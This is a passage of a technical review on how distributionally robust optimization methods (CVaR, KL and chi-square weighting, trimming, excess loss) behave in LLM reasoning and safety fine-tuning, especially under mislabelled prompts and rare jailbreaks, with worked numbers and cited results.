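Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, introduced Prompt-GDRO, which sorts mathematics problems into 10-percentage-point bins by the model's success rate on recent attempts at each problem. A problem changes bins only when its success rate has clearly crossed a boundary, so random variation doesn't keep moving it back and forth.

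Each bin's weight is proportional to exp(η × S), where S is a running average of the bin's mean loss. Unlike the weights in Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm, these follow recent losses and don't sharpen indefinitely. In the ideal case, the method minimizes the earlier log-sum-exp loss at a temperature of 1/η, but over bins instead of prompts and with a sum instead of an average. This loss is at least the largest bin loss and exceeds it by at most (log B)/η, where B is the number of bins. With ten bins, the gap is at most 2.3 for η = 1 and 0.23 for η = 10.

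Panaganti and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on about 14,000 problems and measured pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight responses is correct. Their baseline was GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same problem.

| Model size | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% | 9.7% |
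| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 13.1% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 9.0% |

The gains are 5 to 7 percentage points. Average accuracy over the eight responses also rose on all six test sets. The figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they are probably all somewhat too high. In a smaller test on the MATH benchmark, accuracy on the worst group was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with group DRO on class-based groups and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO.

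It is less clear that the method gave more weight to the hardest problems. GRPO standardizes the rewards for each problem so that they average zero across its responses. This makes the reward part of the loss zero for every problem before the model's first update on a batch, however often the model solves it. Only the KL penalty remains, so the weights may reflect how much the model has changed on a problem as much as how often it fails. In training, much of the weight went to problems with recent success rates between 60% and 90%. This may help learning, since a problem that the model never solves provides no examples of a correct response. A safety developer who wants weight to follow failures should calculate it directly from the failure rate.

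Panaganti and colleagues also kept the weights fixed and varied how many responses the model samples for each bin, with the average held at four per problem. This raised pass@8 by 9% to 11%, about as much as changing the weights. They show that the gradient is least noisy when the number of responses is proportional to the square root of the bin's variance, so a bin with four times the variance should get twice as many responses. The same approach might suit prompts that only occasionally draw harmful responses.

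### What is known about harm categories

None of these experiments reweighted harm categories and then measured safety in each. Most of the evidence for group DRO comes from image classification, pretraining, clinical text and mathematics. Chen and colleagues' work is the closest to safety fine-tuning, but they grouped examples by fragility, not harm category, and reported only the overall share of harmful responses.

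Measurements by category do show large differences. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) tested WildGuard, the classifier that judged responses in the Self-RedTeam experiments, before and after fine-tuning on Alpaca's ordinary instructions. Attack success rose in 14 of 22 harm categories, including by 30 percentage points for malware and hacking, 20 for sexual content, and about 19 each for hate speech and illegal goods. For chemical and biological harm, misinformation and expert advice, it started at zero and hardly changed. The paper suggests that WildGuard's original training covered those topics better.

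Weights based on loss before fine-tuning would have been low for the categories at zero, and for these three that would have done little harm. But a low starting rate wasn't always a safe guide. For physical harm, attack success was zero both before and after ordinary fine-tuning but rose to 10% with the paper's proposed defence. The paper attributes the rise to the safe prompts used to build the defence, too few of which were about physical harm, and recommends choosing those prompts category by category.

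## How much harm do mislabelled prompts and outliers do?

DRO gives extra weight to any prompt with a high loss, whether the model is failing on it or its label is wrong. For example, if a harmful request has a compliant answer as its target, the loss is high when the model correctly refuses. Outliers such as corrupted text can also have high losses. A few mislabelled prompts or outliers can influence a model far more under DRO than under average-loss training.

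### How the weights amplify bad labels

Suppose a fraction ε of the examples is mislabelled and these examples have the highest losses in the data. CVaR can multiply each one's weight by 1/α, so together they get this share of the total:

$$\min\Big(1,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\Big)$$

If 2% of labels are wrong and those examples have the highest losses, training on only the highest-loss fraction α of examples raises the mislabelled share to 20% at α = 0.1 and 100% at α = 0.02. The share would be 2% if training averaged the loss over all examples.

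The assumption about losses becomes more realistic as the model improves. If we count only the choice between refusing and complying, a model that is equally likely to do either has a loss of 0.69 whether the label is right or wrong. Once it makes the right choice 95% of the time, its loss is 0.05 on a correctly labelled prompt and 3.0 on a mislabelled one. At 99.9%, the losses are 0.001 and 6.9.

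CVaR caps the weight that any one prompt can get, but KL weighting at a fixed temperature does not. Suppose the prompt with a loss of 4 in the earlier ten-prompt example is mislabelled. At temperature 1, it gets 75% of the weight. The hardest correctly labelled prompt, with a loss of 2, gets 10%, but would get 40% if the developer removed the mislabelled one. Raising the temperature to 4 cuts the mislabelled prompt's weight to 21%, but the prompt with a loss of 2 then gets only 13%, little more than the 10% it would get under averaging.

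A fixed radius does limit the damage. In a KL ball of radius ρ, the largest share w that a fraction ε of the examples can reach satisfies

$$w\log\frac{w}{\varepsilon}+(1-w)\log\frac{1-w}{1-\varepsilon}=\rho$$

When 2% of the labels are wrong, w is about 11% at a radius of 0.1 and 37% at 0.8, the largest radius that Zhang and colleagues chose for WARDEN.

To see what these shares do to a model's behaviour, suppose many harmful requests are so similar that the model has to treat them all alike. A fraction ε of them has a compliant answer as the target. If the model refuses with probability p, its loss is −log p on the correctly labelled requests and −log(1 − p) on the others. When the mislabelled requests have a share w of the weight, the weighted loss is

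$$-(1-w)\log p-w\log(1-p)$$

This is lowest at p = 1 − w. With 2% bad labels, averaging trains the model to refuse 98% of the time, and CVaR at α = 0.1 trains it to refuse 80% of the time. If ε/α is above one half, the CVaR solution is to refuse half the time. If the model refused less often than that, the correctly labelled requests would have the higher loss and the adversary would switch to them.

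| Share of labels that are wrong | Refusals: averaging | CVaR, α = 0.1 | Chi-square, ρ = 0.5 | KL, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 2% | 98% | 80% | 84% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 95% | 50% | 73% | 81% |

CVaR does worse than the other two sets when bad labels are common and better when they are rare. In the chi-square ball, the mislabelled requests get a share of the total weight equal to ε + √(2ρε(1 − ε)), which shrinks only with the square root of ε. One wrong label in 10,000 counts about 100 times as much as under averaging, compared with 10 times under CVaR. A model that memorized each request separately would not have to compromise between the mislabelled requests and the rest, but it would learn to comply with the mislabelled ones.

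### Removing outliers and adding them back

In *DORO*, Zhai and colleagues tested how much real outliers matter, starting with COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a person will reoffend within two years. They trained a two-layer network on 5,049 examples using the average loss, CVaR or a chi-square ball, and measured accuracy on four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. Both DRO methods were less accurate than averaging, overall and on the worst group, and their accuracy fluctuated widely during training. The DRO losses still fell steadily, so the optimizer was working.

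Zhai and colleagues then trained a model to minimise average loss, discarded the 200 examples with the highest loss, and started again on the rest. After five rounds, 4,049 examples remained. Both DRO methods were accurate and stable on these. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, training on average loss did only slightly worse, but both DRO methods became much less accurate and unstable again.

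The flipped labels are the better evidence, because discarding the fifth of the data with the highest loss also removes valid but difficult examples. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may do this. Even their best COMPAS models were right only about 70% of the time, so many of the discarded examples were probably accurate records of people whose behaviour couldn't be predicted from the available facts. These examples cause the same problem for DRO as wrong labels do, because a model can lower its loss on them only by memorizing individual cases.

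### Trimming the highest losses

The remedy in *DORO* is to ignore the very highest losses before applying DRO to the rest. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the loss on every example in the batch.
2. Set aside the fraction ε with the highest losses.
3. Calculate the CVaR or chi-square loss of the remaining examples and update the model to reduce it.

An example the method removes can return in a later step if its loss is no longer among the highest. In the ten-prompt example, ε = 0.1 removes the prompt with a loss of 4. CVaR at α = 0.2 then puts 56% of the weight on the prompt with a loss of 2 and 44% on one with a loss of 1, and the worst-case loss falls from 3.0 to 1.56. Removing the prompt is an improvement if it was mislabelled, but if it was a real jailbreak, training now ignores the prompt where training is most needed.

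Zhai and colleagues compared the methods on COMPAS, the CelebA photos and CivilComments, which contains about 269,000 online comments labelled as toxic or not. They used a small image network for CelebA and BERT for CivilComments. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Dataset | Averaging | CVaR | CVaR, trimmed | Chi-square | Chi-square, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
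| COMPAS | 68.8 ± 0.2% | 68.2 ± 0.3% | 69.1 ± 0.1% | 67.3 ± 0.6% | 69.2 ± 0.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9 ± 2.0% | 66.4 ± 2.3% | 72.2 ± 3.1% | 67.8 ± 3.2% | 68.3 ± 1.8% |
| CivilComments | 64.6 ± 2.5% | 63.9 ± 4.4% | 68.0 ± 2.1% | 65.6 ± 1.5% | 67.2 ± 2.5% |

Trimming helped in all six comparisons. CivilComments is the closest of the three datasets to safety training, and CVaR did no better than averaging on it until Zhai and colleagues added trimming. But they ran each method only five times on that dataset. Trimmed CVaR beat averaging by 3.4 points, barely more than the margin of error of about 3.2, and its gain over plain CVaR was within the margin.

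The comparison also favoured trimming because it had an extra setting to adjust. Zhai and colleagues tuned both ε and α for worst-group accuracy, and plain DRO is the same method with ε set to zero. For every method, they also used group labels to pick the best version of the model from each run. Choosing a model without such labels is much harder, as a later section explains.

The best amount of trimming varied widely between datasets. On COMPAS, both trimmed methods removed 20% of each batch. On CivilComments they removed one comment from each batch of 128, and on CelebA trimmed CVaR removed two photos from each batch of 400. With α fixed at 0.2 on CelebA, removing two photos per batch from a tail of about 80 raised worst-group accuracy from 49.9% to 72.2%, though trimming more eventually lowered it again. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that about 0.5% of CelebA consists of outliers, which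 is roughly the share that the best setting removed.

Trimming made DRO training more stable, but still less stable than averaging. On CelebA, the worst group's accuracy varied between epochs with a standard deviation of 8.6 points under averaging, 21.5 under CVaR and 16.8 under trimmed CVaR. For chi-square DRO, the standard deviation was 19.1 without trimming and 13.0 with it. Either the trimming missed many outliers or DRO has other sources of instability, such as the small number of examples that determine each step.

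*DORO* trims from the first step, when losses are a poor guide to which labels are wrong. *PORT* (2026), a method for training language models on preferences, derives a condition under which reducing the weight of noisy examples helps: the chance that a label is wrong must exceed the model's own uncertainty about the right choice. If errors are random, the condition fails at the start of training, when the model's uncertainty is one half, and reducing an example's weight then removes more correct signal than noise. With 2% wrong labels, the condition holds only once the model is more than 98% confident. Trimming only the highest losses is a different rule, but the analysis suggests waiting until the model has learned something.

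### What the theorems promise

Zhai and colleagues assume that the training distribution is a mixture:

$$P_{\text{train}}=(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon\tilde P$$

P is the clean distribution, and P̃ can be anything. The loss can't be negative, and its average 2k-th power on clean data must be at most σ²ᵏ, which limits how often very large losses occur among valid examples. Consider the model that minimizes the trimmed objective, and compare its worst-case loss on clean data with the lowest possible. Leaving out factors that depend on α, ρ and k, the difference is at most of order

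$$\text{CVaR: }\ \sigma\,\varepsilon^{\,1-\frac{1}{2k}}\qquad\qquad \text{chi-square: }\ \sigma\,\varepsilon^{\,\frac12-\frac{1}{2k}}$$

The chi-square result requires k above 1. With k = 2, cutting the share of bad examples from 1.6% to 0.1% divides the CVaR bound by eight but only halves the chi-square bound. As k grows, the CVaR rate approaches ε and the chi-square rate approaches √ε, the same pattern as the weight shares above.

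No method can achieve better rates, because the same training data can have two explanations. Suppose model A has a loss of 5 on 2% of the prompts and 0 on the rest, while model B has a loss of 0.5 on every prompt. At α = 0.1, A's CVaR is 5 × 0.02/0.1 = 1, so B is better if the 2% are genuine. If they are mislabelled, A's loss on the clean data is 0 and A is better. No algorithm can distinguish these cases from the training data alone, and in either case the wrong model's CVaR is 0.5 higher than the right one's. At α = 0.05, A's CVaR is 2, so if B's loss were 1 on every prompt, the difference would be 1 in either case. The unavoidable error therefore grows in proportion to 1/α.

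A further theorem covers groups. If every group makes up at least a fraction α of the clean data and the average squared loss is at most σ², the loss on the worst group is at most the larger of two quantities. One is three times the trimmed CVaR, and the other is

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

With σ = 1, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the second quantity is about 4.3. But the assumption on squared losses already limits the average loss of any group of that size to σ/√α, or about 3.2. The theorem therefore adds nothing at 2% contamination. At α = 0.1, it can improve on that limit only if less than about 1.1% of the data is bad.

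These results concern the exact minimizer of the trimmed objective. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, 2025) object that nobody has proved the batch algorithm comes close to that minimizer. They also consider the assumptions unconventional, because the theorems don't reduce to the standard guarantees of robust statistics when there is no distribution shift.

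### Why sensitivity grows as α shrinks

Robust statistics studies estimation from corrupted data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) distinguishes it from DRO by when the data changes. Robust statistics addresses contamination of the training data before the developer fits a model, whereas DRO addresses a shift in the data that the model receives afterwards.

Methods for noisy labels often give high losses less weight, like the negative tilting described earlier. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) uses the same kind of ball as DRO but takes the best distribution in it instead of the worst, on the reasoning that examples with high losses are more likely to have wrong labels. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, this optimistic version reproduces many classical estimators from robust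 statistics. In the ten-prompt example, with a KL penalty at temperature 1, the optimistic version would give 0.3% of the weight to the prompt with a loss of 4, 2% to the valid prompt with a loss of 2, and 14% to each easy prompt.

If losses are bounded, a bad example can do only limited damage to CVaR. Mansouri (2026), in *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning*, calculates the limit exactly, because privacy methods need to know how much one person's record can affect a result. If losses lie between 0 and B, changing one of n records changes the CVaR by at most

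$$B\,\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{1}{n\alpha}\Big\}$$

This maximum occurs when every loss is 0 and one changes to B. With 5,000 prompts and B = 1, one bad label can change the mean by up to 0.0002, the CVaR at α = 0.1 by up to 0.002, and the CVaR at α = 0.01 by up to 0.02. In a batch of 64, it can change the CVaR at α = 0.1 by up to 0.16.

Averaging isn't safe either if the loss is unbounded. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) considers replacing a fraction ε of the data with a single value κ. The mean becomes (1 − ε) times the old mean plus εκ, so a large enough κ can move it arbitrarily far. The paper shows that a broad class of risk measures is no more robust than the mean. A quantile, such as the loss that 10% of prompts exceed, hardly moves if the contaminated fraction is below 10%. CVaR is still sensitive to the bad values because it averages the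 losses beyond the quantile.

Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, study losses that are unbounded but not too wild. They assume that the average of the loss raised to the power 1 + λ is finite, for some λ between 0 and 1. If contamination moves the data distribution by a total variation distance of d, and the contaminated losses obey the same condition, the CVaR changes by at most a constant times

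$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\,d^{\,\lambda/(1+\lambda)}$$

The exponent is provably the best possible. Going from the worst 10% of prompts to the worst 1% makes the bound ten times larger. For λ near 1, offsetting that increase would require reducing the contamination by a factor of 100.

The choice of model can be less stable than the CVaR itself. Mulumudi and colleagues construct a case in which one of two models is clearly better on the true distribution, but changing a single training example reverses which one has the lower measured CVaR. For a dataset of n examples, the probability of this is at least of order n^(−λ), ignoring logarithmic factors. With λ = 0.5 and 10,000 examples, that is at least roughly 1% of datasets, up to a constant factor. The construction needs losses with infinite variance, so it doesn't apply to bounded losses such as the fraction of harmful responses.

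Trimming is necessary as well as useful, at least in regression. You and Liu (2026), in *Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression*, study the average loss between two quantiles, which trimmed CVaR also measures. They call an estimate robust if a small change in the data distribution, even one that adds a few arbitrarily extreme values, can change it only slightly. Under their conditions, the estimate is robust if and only if the method discards some of the largest losses. Discarding the smallest losses, as CVaR does, doesn't affect robustness. Ordinary averaging is not robust because it keeps the largest losses.

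Li and colleagues avoid the problem by using a Wasserstein ball as their ambiguity set. They assume an adversary can inspect the training data and replace any fraction ε of it, and they use the ball to protect against later shifts. For logistic regression and similar linear models, the worst-case loss over this ball equals the average loss plus a penalty on the size of the parameters. Because this objective puts no extra weight on high losses, it doesn't amplify bad labels. Their algorithm also uses a robust estimate of the mean in each update, so that corrupted examples can't dominate the update.

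They prove that the resulting error is at most proportional to √ε, where ε is the fraction of corrupted examples, so reducing corruption from 2% to 0.5% halves the bound. The number of examples needed grows with d/ε, where d is the number of input features. A linear classifier on 4,096 features from a language model would need on the order of 200,000 examples at 2% corruption, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The theory doesn't cover training the language model itself.

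### Noisy labels in other classifiers

Mislabelled examples also harm group DRO, although a single bad label has little effect on a large group's mean loss. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, randomly flipped training labels in the Waterbirds and CelebA datasets. Group DRO's accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group fell from 90.6% to 72.9% with 10% of labels flipped, and to 52.2% with 30% flipped. On CelebA, it fell from 89.3% to 66.9% and 54.8% at the same noise levels. A method that ignores losses and weights examples by their similarity to a small, clean reference set reached 85.3% on the worst Waterbirds group with 30% of labels flipped.

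Rare groups are especially vulnerable to label errors if a developer uses the noisy labels to define the groups. The Waterbirds dataset has about 3,500 photos of landbirds on land and only 56 of waterbirds on land. Flipping 10% of the labels would move about 350 landbirds into the small group, which would then consist mostly of errors. Harm categories could have the same problem. If a category has 100 correctly labelled prompts and annotators mistakenly add 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts, half of the prompts in it will be mislabelled.

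However, label noise doesn't always cancel the benefit of giving hard examples extra weight. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) flipped 10% or 20% of the labels in image datasets, then trained sets of classifiers with extra weight on the highest losses in each batch. This still worked better than giving extra weight to random images or training without DRO. The paper argues that mislabelled images have erratic losses, so they don't dominate the selection for long. That explanation is doubtful, because a wrong label stays wrong in every epoch and its loss should remain high until the model memorizes it.

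### Do these results carry over to language models?

The experiments above used small networks, the largest being BERT, with about 110 million parameters. They also used classification, where a wrong label directly determines the loss. Mislabelled prompts can do the same harm in safety fine-tuning only if they reach the top of the loss ranking and stay there.

Mislabelled prompts may not get the most weight when the loss is cross-entropy on full responses. Suppose a harmful prompt is wrongly paired with a compliant target of 100 tokens. The model gives the first token a probability of 0.1%, a loss of 6.9, but the other 99 tokens follow naturally from it and have a loss of only 0.5 each. The average loss per token is 0.56. A correct refusal with unusual wording could easily average 0.7 and get more weight. The worst amplification of wrong labels is therefore more likely when the loss depends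 mainly on the choice between two responses, as in preference training, or when a judge marks each response as harmful or safe, in which case the judge's errors act as wrong labels.

The harm also depends on whether the model memorizes the bad labels. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites earlier findings that neural networks learn correct patterns before they memorize wrong labels, and that low-rank updates limit memorization. Both effects should protect a model trained on the average loss. But under DRO, a mislabelled prompt that the model hasn't memorized keeps its high loss, and so keeps its extra weight.

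The same paper measured how well language models tolerate wrong labels under average-loss training. The results below are from a test of classifying reviews as positive or negative.

| Labels flipped | GPT-2 | Qwen2-0.5B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| 20% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 91.6% |
| 30% | 88.8% | 81.6% | 95.1% |
| 40% | 75.5% | 57.7% | 85.1% |

CVaR at α = 0.1 can give 2% bad labels 20% of the weight, and 4% bad labels 40%. If that weight had the same effect as an equal share of flipped labels, 2% bad labels would lower these models' accuracy by up to 4 points, and 4% would lower it by 9 to 37. This estimate is rough because CVaR also ignores most of the correctly labelled examples, and Llama-2's rise at 30% suggests that results vary between runs. Label errors may also do more harm in safety training than in sentiment classification. The paper cites 2024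 work by Qi and colleagues in which as few as ten adversarial examples compromised a model's safety training.

Hard examples can also harm a language model when their labels are right. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) ranked preference data by the loss of models that had not trained on it. They used DPO to train four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For both datasets, the models gave better answers when trained without the hardest 40% or 50% of the examples. That share is far larger than the 1% or less that *DORO* trimmed from photos and comments.

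To test whether wrong labels were the cause, Gao and colleagues reversed the preferences in the hardest 40% of one dataset. This didn't help, so they concluded that mislabelling wasn't the main problem. But the test rules out only a very high error rate, because if a quarter of those labels had been wrong, reversing them all would have left three-quarters wrong. They argue instead that the hardest examples were beyond the models' abilities. In support of this, the best share of the data to train on rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Larger models may therefore benefit from hard prompts that would hurt a small one, although greater capacity doesn't correct wrong labels.

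## How can a rare real attack be told from a mislabelled prompt?

A rule that uses only the loss can't distinguish a new attack from a labelling mistake, because both are rare and have high losses. Suppose two prompts both have a refusal as the target response, and the model gives each refusal a probability of 5%, so both losses are 3.0. One prompt hides a request for malware in a new kind of puzzle. The other asks how to kill a Linux process, and an annotator labelled it harmful by mistake. CVaR, chi-square and KL weighting give the two prompts equal weight, so training makes refusal more likely on both. Trimming the highest losses removes both. To keep the malware puzzle and correct the Linux question's label, a developer needs information besides the loss.

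### How often safety labels are wrong

Annotators often disagree about which prompts are harmful, especially near the boundary. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) collected new human labels for 1,275 prompts that were hard for a set of classifiers to label. The new labels matched the dataset's original ones on only 72% of prompts. Annotators agree more often on typical prompts. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), which covers requests involving images, two annotators chose whether to allow, warn, review or refuse, and agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 labels. Language models used as annotators also disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of them gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of BeaverTails samples.

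Judges also misread responses. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that about one in six flags from a dedicated safety classifier was wrong, while three general chat models used as judges missed between 35% and 94% of harmful responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged during attacks, and by its counts people rated 5,205 of them harmless. This false-alarm rate is unusually high because some of the attacks try thousands of variations and keep whatever the judge flags. But a training rule that gives the most weight to the responses with the worst scores selects for the same mistakes.

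Rewriting can also introduce errors. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *VEILED-SH*, had language models rewrite posts about self-harm for settings such as a counselling chat. They accepted only models that failed an automated check of risk severity at most 5% of the time, yet human reviewers of 270 rewrites put the failure rate at 10.1%. An attacker's rewrites can also fail, and if one is no longer harmful but its target is still a refusal, the prompt is mislabelled. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) guards against this in testing by judging each response against the original request, so a harmless rewrite doesn't count as a successful attack. In training, the developer would also have to change the target or discard the prompt, as AdvGame's faithfulness judge does.

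Some prompts have no acceptable target response in the dataset. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the model rated 82.2% of the preferred responses unsafe. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that only 1.4% of the preferences in the same dataset are wrong. Both figures could be right, because the annotators marked the safer of two responses even when both were harmful, so a correctly preferred response can still be unfit as a target.

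For other prompts, experts disagree on what a good response would be. Tan and colleagues asked six practitioners to label the same 30 messages for intent, purpose and suitable response. On average, two clinicians agreed on only about half of the labels that either had chosen, as did two peer-support workers.

### Excess loss on single prompts

Excess loss can separate the malware puzzle from the Linux question if a reference model already handles similar attacks. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, derived this measure by asking which example would most reduce the loss on a holdout set, meaning data kept out of training. Let D be the data used so far, H the holdout set, and (x, y) a candidate example. Bayes' rule gives

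$$\log p(H\mid D,(x,y))=\log p(H\mid D)+\log p(y\mid x;D,H)-\log p(y\mid x;D)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every candidate. The best candidate is therefore the one whose loss would fall most if the model also learned from the holdout set. Mindermann and colleagues approximate this by training a separate reference model on the holdout set alone:

$$\text{excess loss}=L(y\mid x;D)-L(y\mid x;H)$$

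At each step, they computed the excess loss of each example in a large batch and trained on the tenth with the highest values. They compared this with choosing examples at random and with choosing the tenth with the highest ordinary loss, which is CVaR at α = 0.1 within the batch. The table shows final accuracy on two image datasets and on SST-2, a dataset for classifying sentiment in text.

| Dataset | Random | Highest loss | Highest excess loss |
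|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 90% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% wrong labels | 85% | 28% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54% | 42% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% wrong labels | 50% | 4% | 60% |
| SST-2 | 90% | 87% | 92% |

On clean CIFAR-10, selecting training examples by high loss worked better than selecting them at random. With 10% wrong labels, its performance collapsed, as expected when there are enough mislabelled examples to fill the whole high-loss tail. Selecting by excess loss, which is the model's loss minus a reference model's loss, avoided the collapse because the reference model couldn't predict the wrong labels either.

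A reference model trained on correct labels would answer the Linux question, so its loss on the mistaken refusal would also be about 3.0 and the excess loss near zero. If the holdout set contained similar puzzles, the reference loss on the malware puzzle might be 0.2, and the excess loss 2.8. But if the reference model has the same gap as the model being trained, as can happen with harm categories, both losses are about 3.0 and the method ignores the attack. Mindermann and colleagues intend the method to ignore rare inputs, because learning them does little for average performance on new data. In safety training this is a serious fault, because attackers look for inputs that the developer hasn't covered.

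A second assumption is that the holdout labels don't repeat the training set's mistakes. If annotators routinely label questions about killing processes as harmful, the reference model learns to refuse them, and the Linux question gets a high excess loss. A small, carefully checked holdout set that includes recently discovered attacks would reduce both problems, but it can't contain attacks nobody has found.

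A reference model from another family might also help. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested seven models on 6,000 prompts. At least one model failed on 509 of the prompts, but all seven failed on only 18. Another developer's model will therefore often refuse an attack that works on the model in training, whereas most capable models should answer the Linux question. A jailbreak that works on every model would still look like a labelling error. A reference model from the same family would help less, since 43 prompts defeated all three Gemma models and no others.

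### Neighbouring examples and second judges

Similar prompts can reveal a wrong label. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, found the 15 nearest neighbours of each record and showed them to a language model, one at a time, as worked examples. They flagged a record if its neighbours raised or lowered the probability of its label by an unusual amount, then gave it to a second language model with the neighbour that contradicted it most. On HH-RLHF, a large set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, the second model found errors 2.2 times as often in flagged records as in random ones.

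A new attack has few close neighbours, so comparing it with ordinary prompts could make its correct label look wrong. Song and colleagues therefore keep any record that is among the 15 neighbours of at most one other record. This protects the malware puzzle, but also an isolated prompt with a wrong label. Correcting or removing the other flagged records raised accuracy on held-out preferences by only 0.5% to 0.6%.

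A model's predictions over the course of training can also help tell the two apart. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) reports that predictions on mislabelled images usually disagreed with the given label throughout training, while predictions on hard but correctly labelled images were mixed. This method can fail for the same reason as excess loss, because the model's predictions on a jailbreak that keeps working also keep disagreeing with the label.

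A second judge helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the first. Suppose 50 of 10,000 responses are harmful, and each judge catches 90% of harmful responses but wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. The first judge flags 45 harmful responses and about 100 safe ones, so only 31% of its flags are right. If the second judge's errors are independent, both judges flag about 41 harmful responses and one safe one, so 98% of the responses they both flag are harmful. If the second judge repeats three-quarters of the first judge's false alarms, that share falls to 35%.

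Automated judges share mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four judges on responses that people had labelled. When the other three were all wrong, the remaining judge was right only 17–30% of the time. These were hard cases, since an automated judge had already flagged every response, but high-loss prompts are likely to be hard cases too. Removing the pairs that a second judge disputes may not improve training either. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) removed pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF when a safety classifier rated the rejected response clearly safer than the preferred one, and found no reliable improvement in the balance between safety and helpfulness.

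### Human review and limits on weight

DRO makes human review more practical by showing which labels matter most. With 5,000 prompts and CVaR at α = 0.01, only 50 prompts have any weight at a given step. Checking prompts in order of weight also finds more errors than checking at random. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) suggests relabelling a random 5% of the data to estimate the overall error rate. If 100 of the 5,000 labels are wrong and all of those prompts are among the 500 with the highest losses, a random sample of 250 prompts contains about 5 of them, while 250 drawn at random from the top 500 contain about 50.

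Human review depends on people recognizing the right answer, which they are least likely to do on the prompts that need checking. *RLTHF* (2025), which sends difficult examples to human annotators, warns that those examples also include existing label errors. Any mistakes the reviewers made would also be on heavily weighted prompts. *Guarding with Judgment* used a separate model to check its two annotators. It sent 4,032 cases to adjudication because the annotators disagreed with each other, and 932 more because the model's label differed from theirs.

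Discarding every disputed example is risky too. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, an extra rater settled 143 disputed prompt-response pairs and judged 57 harmful. Including all 143 raised the measured harm rate from 17.5% to 23.6%. Automatically reversing suspicious labels isn't a good alternative, since it didn't help when Gao and colleagues tried it on their hardest preference pairs.

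CVaR caps each prompt's weight, which limits the damage from an isolated labelling error that nobody catches, but not from common errors. The cap also limits how much the model learns from a new, correctly labelled attack. With 5,000 prompts and α = 0.1, either kind of prompt can have at most 0.2% of the weight. Once a reviewer has confirmed the attack, the developer can add reworded versions of it. Twenty versions could together have up to 4% of the weight, and would also teach the model more than one wording.

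### Why Dr. DPO lowers the weight of hard pairs

Dr. DPO is a preference-training method whose name stands for "distributionally robustifying DPO", but it does the reverse of hard-example weighting. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, choose the distribution q within a KL ball around the data p that maximizes the average log-likelihood of the recorded preferences. Since the DPO loss ℓ is the negative of that log-likelihood,

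$$\max_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_q[-\ell]=-\min_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_q[\ell]$$

Training thus chooses both the model and the distribution to lower the loss, whereas a DRO adversary would raise it. The resulting loss and weights are

$$-\beta'\log\sum_i p_i\,e^{-\ell_i/\beta'},\qquad q_i\propto p_i\,e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}$$

These are the KL formulas from earlier with a negative temperature, like the negative tilting that protects against outliers. Wu and colleagues' own example, in which a correct pair has a loss of 0.1 and a reversed pair has a loss of 1.0, confirms the sign. At β′ = 0.1, the correct pair gets about twice its ordinary weight and the reversed pair gets almost none. This is the best-case distribution in the ball, although Wu and colleagues call it a worst-case distribution. A DRO adversary at the same temperature would put nearly all the weight on the reversed pair. Xu and colleagues' version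 of DPO with a KL ball keeps the usual sign.

The sign also affects the paper's guarantee. The proof gives an upper bound on the log-likelihood under nearby distributions, which is a lower bound on the loss. The guarantee therefore doesn't limit how badly the model could do if the data shifted.

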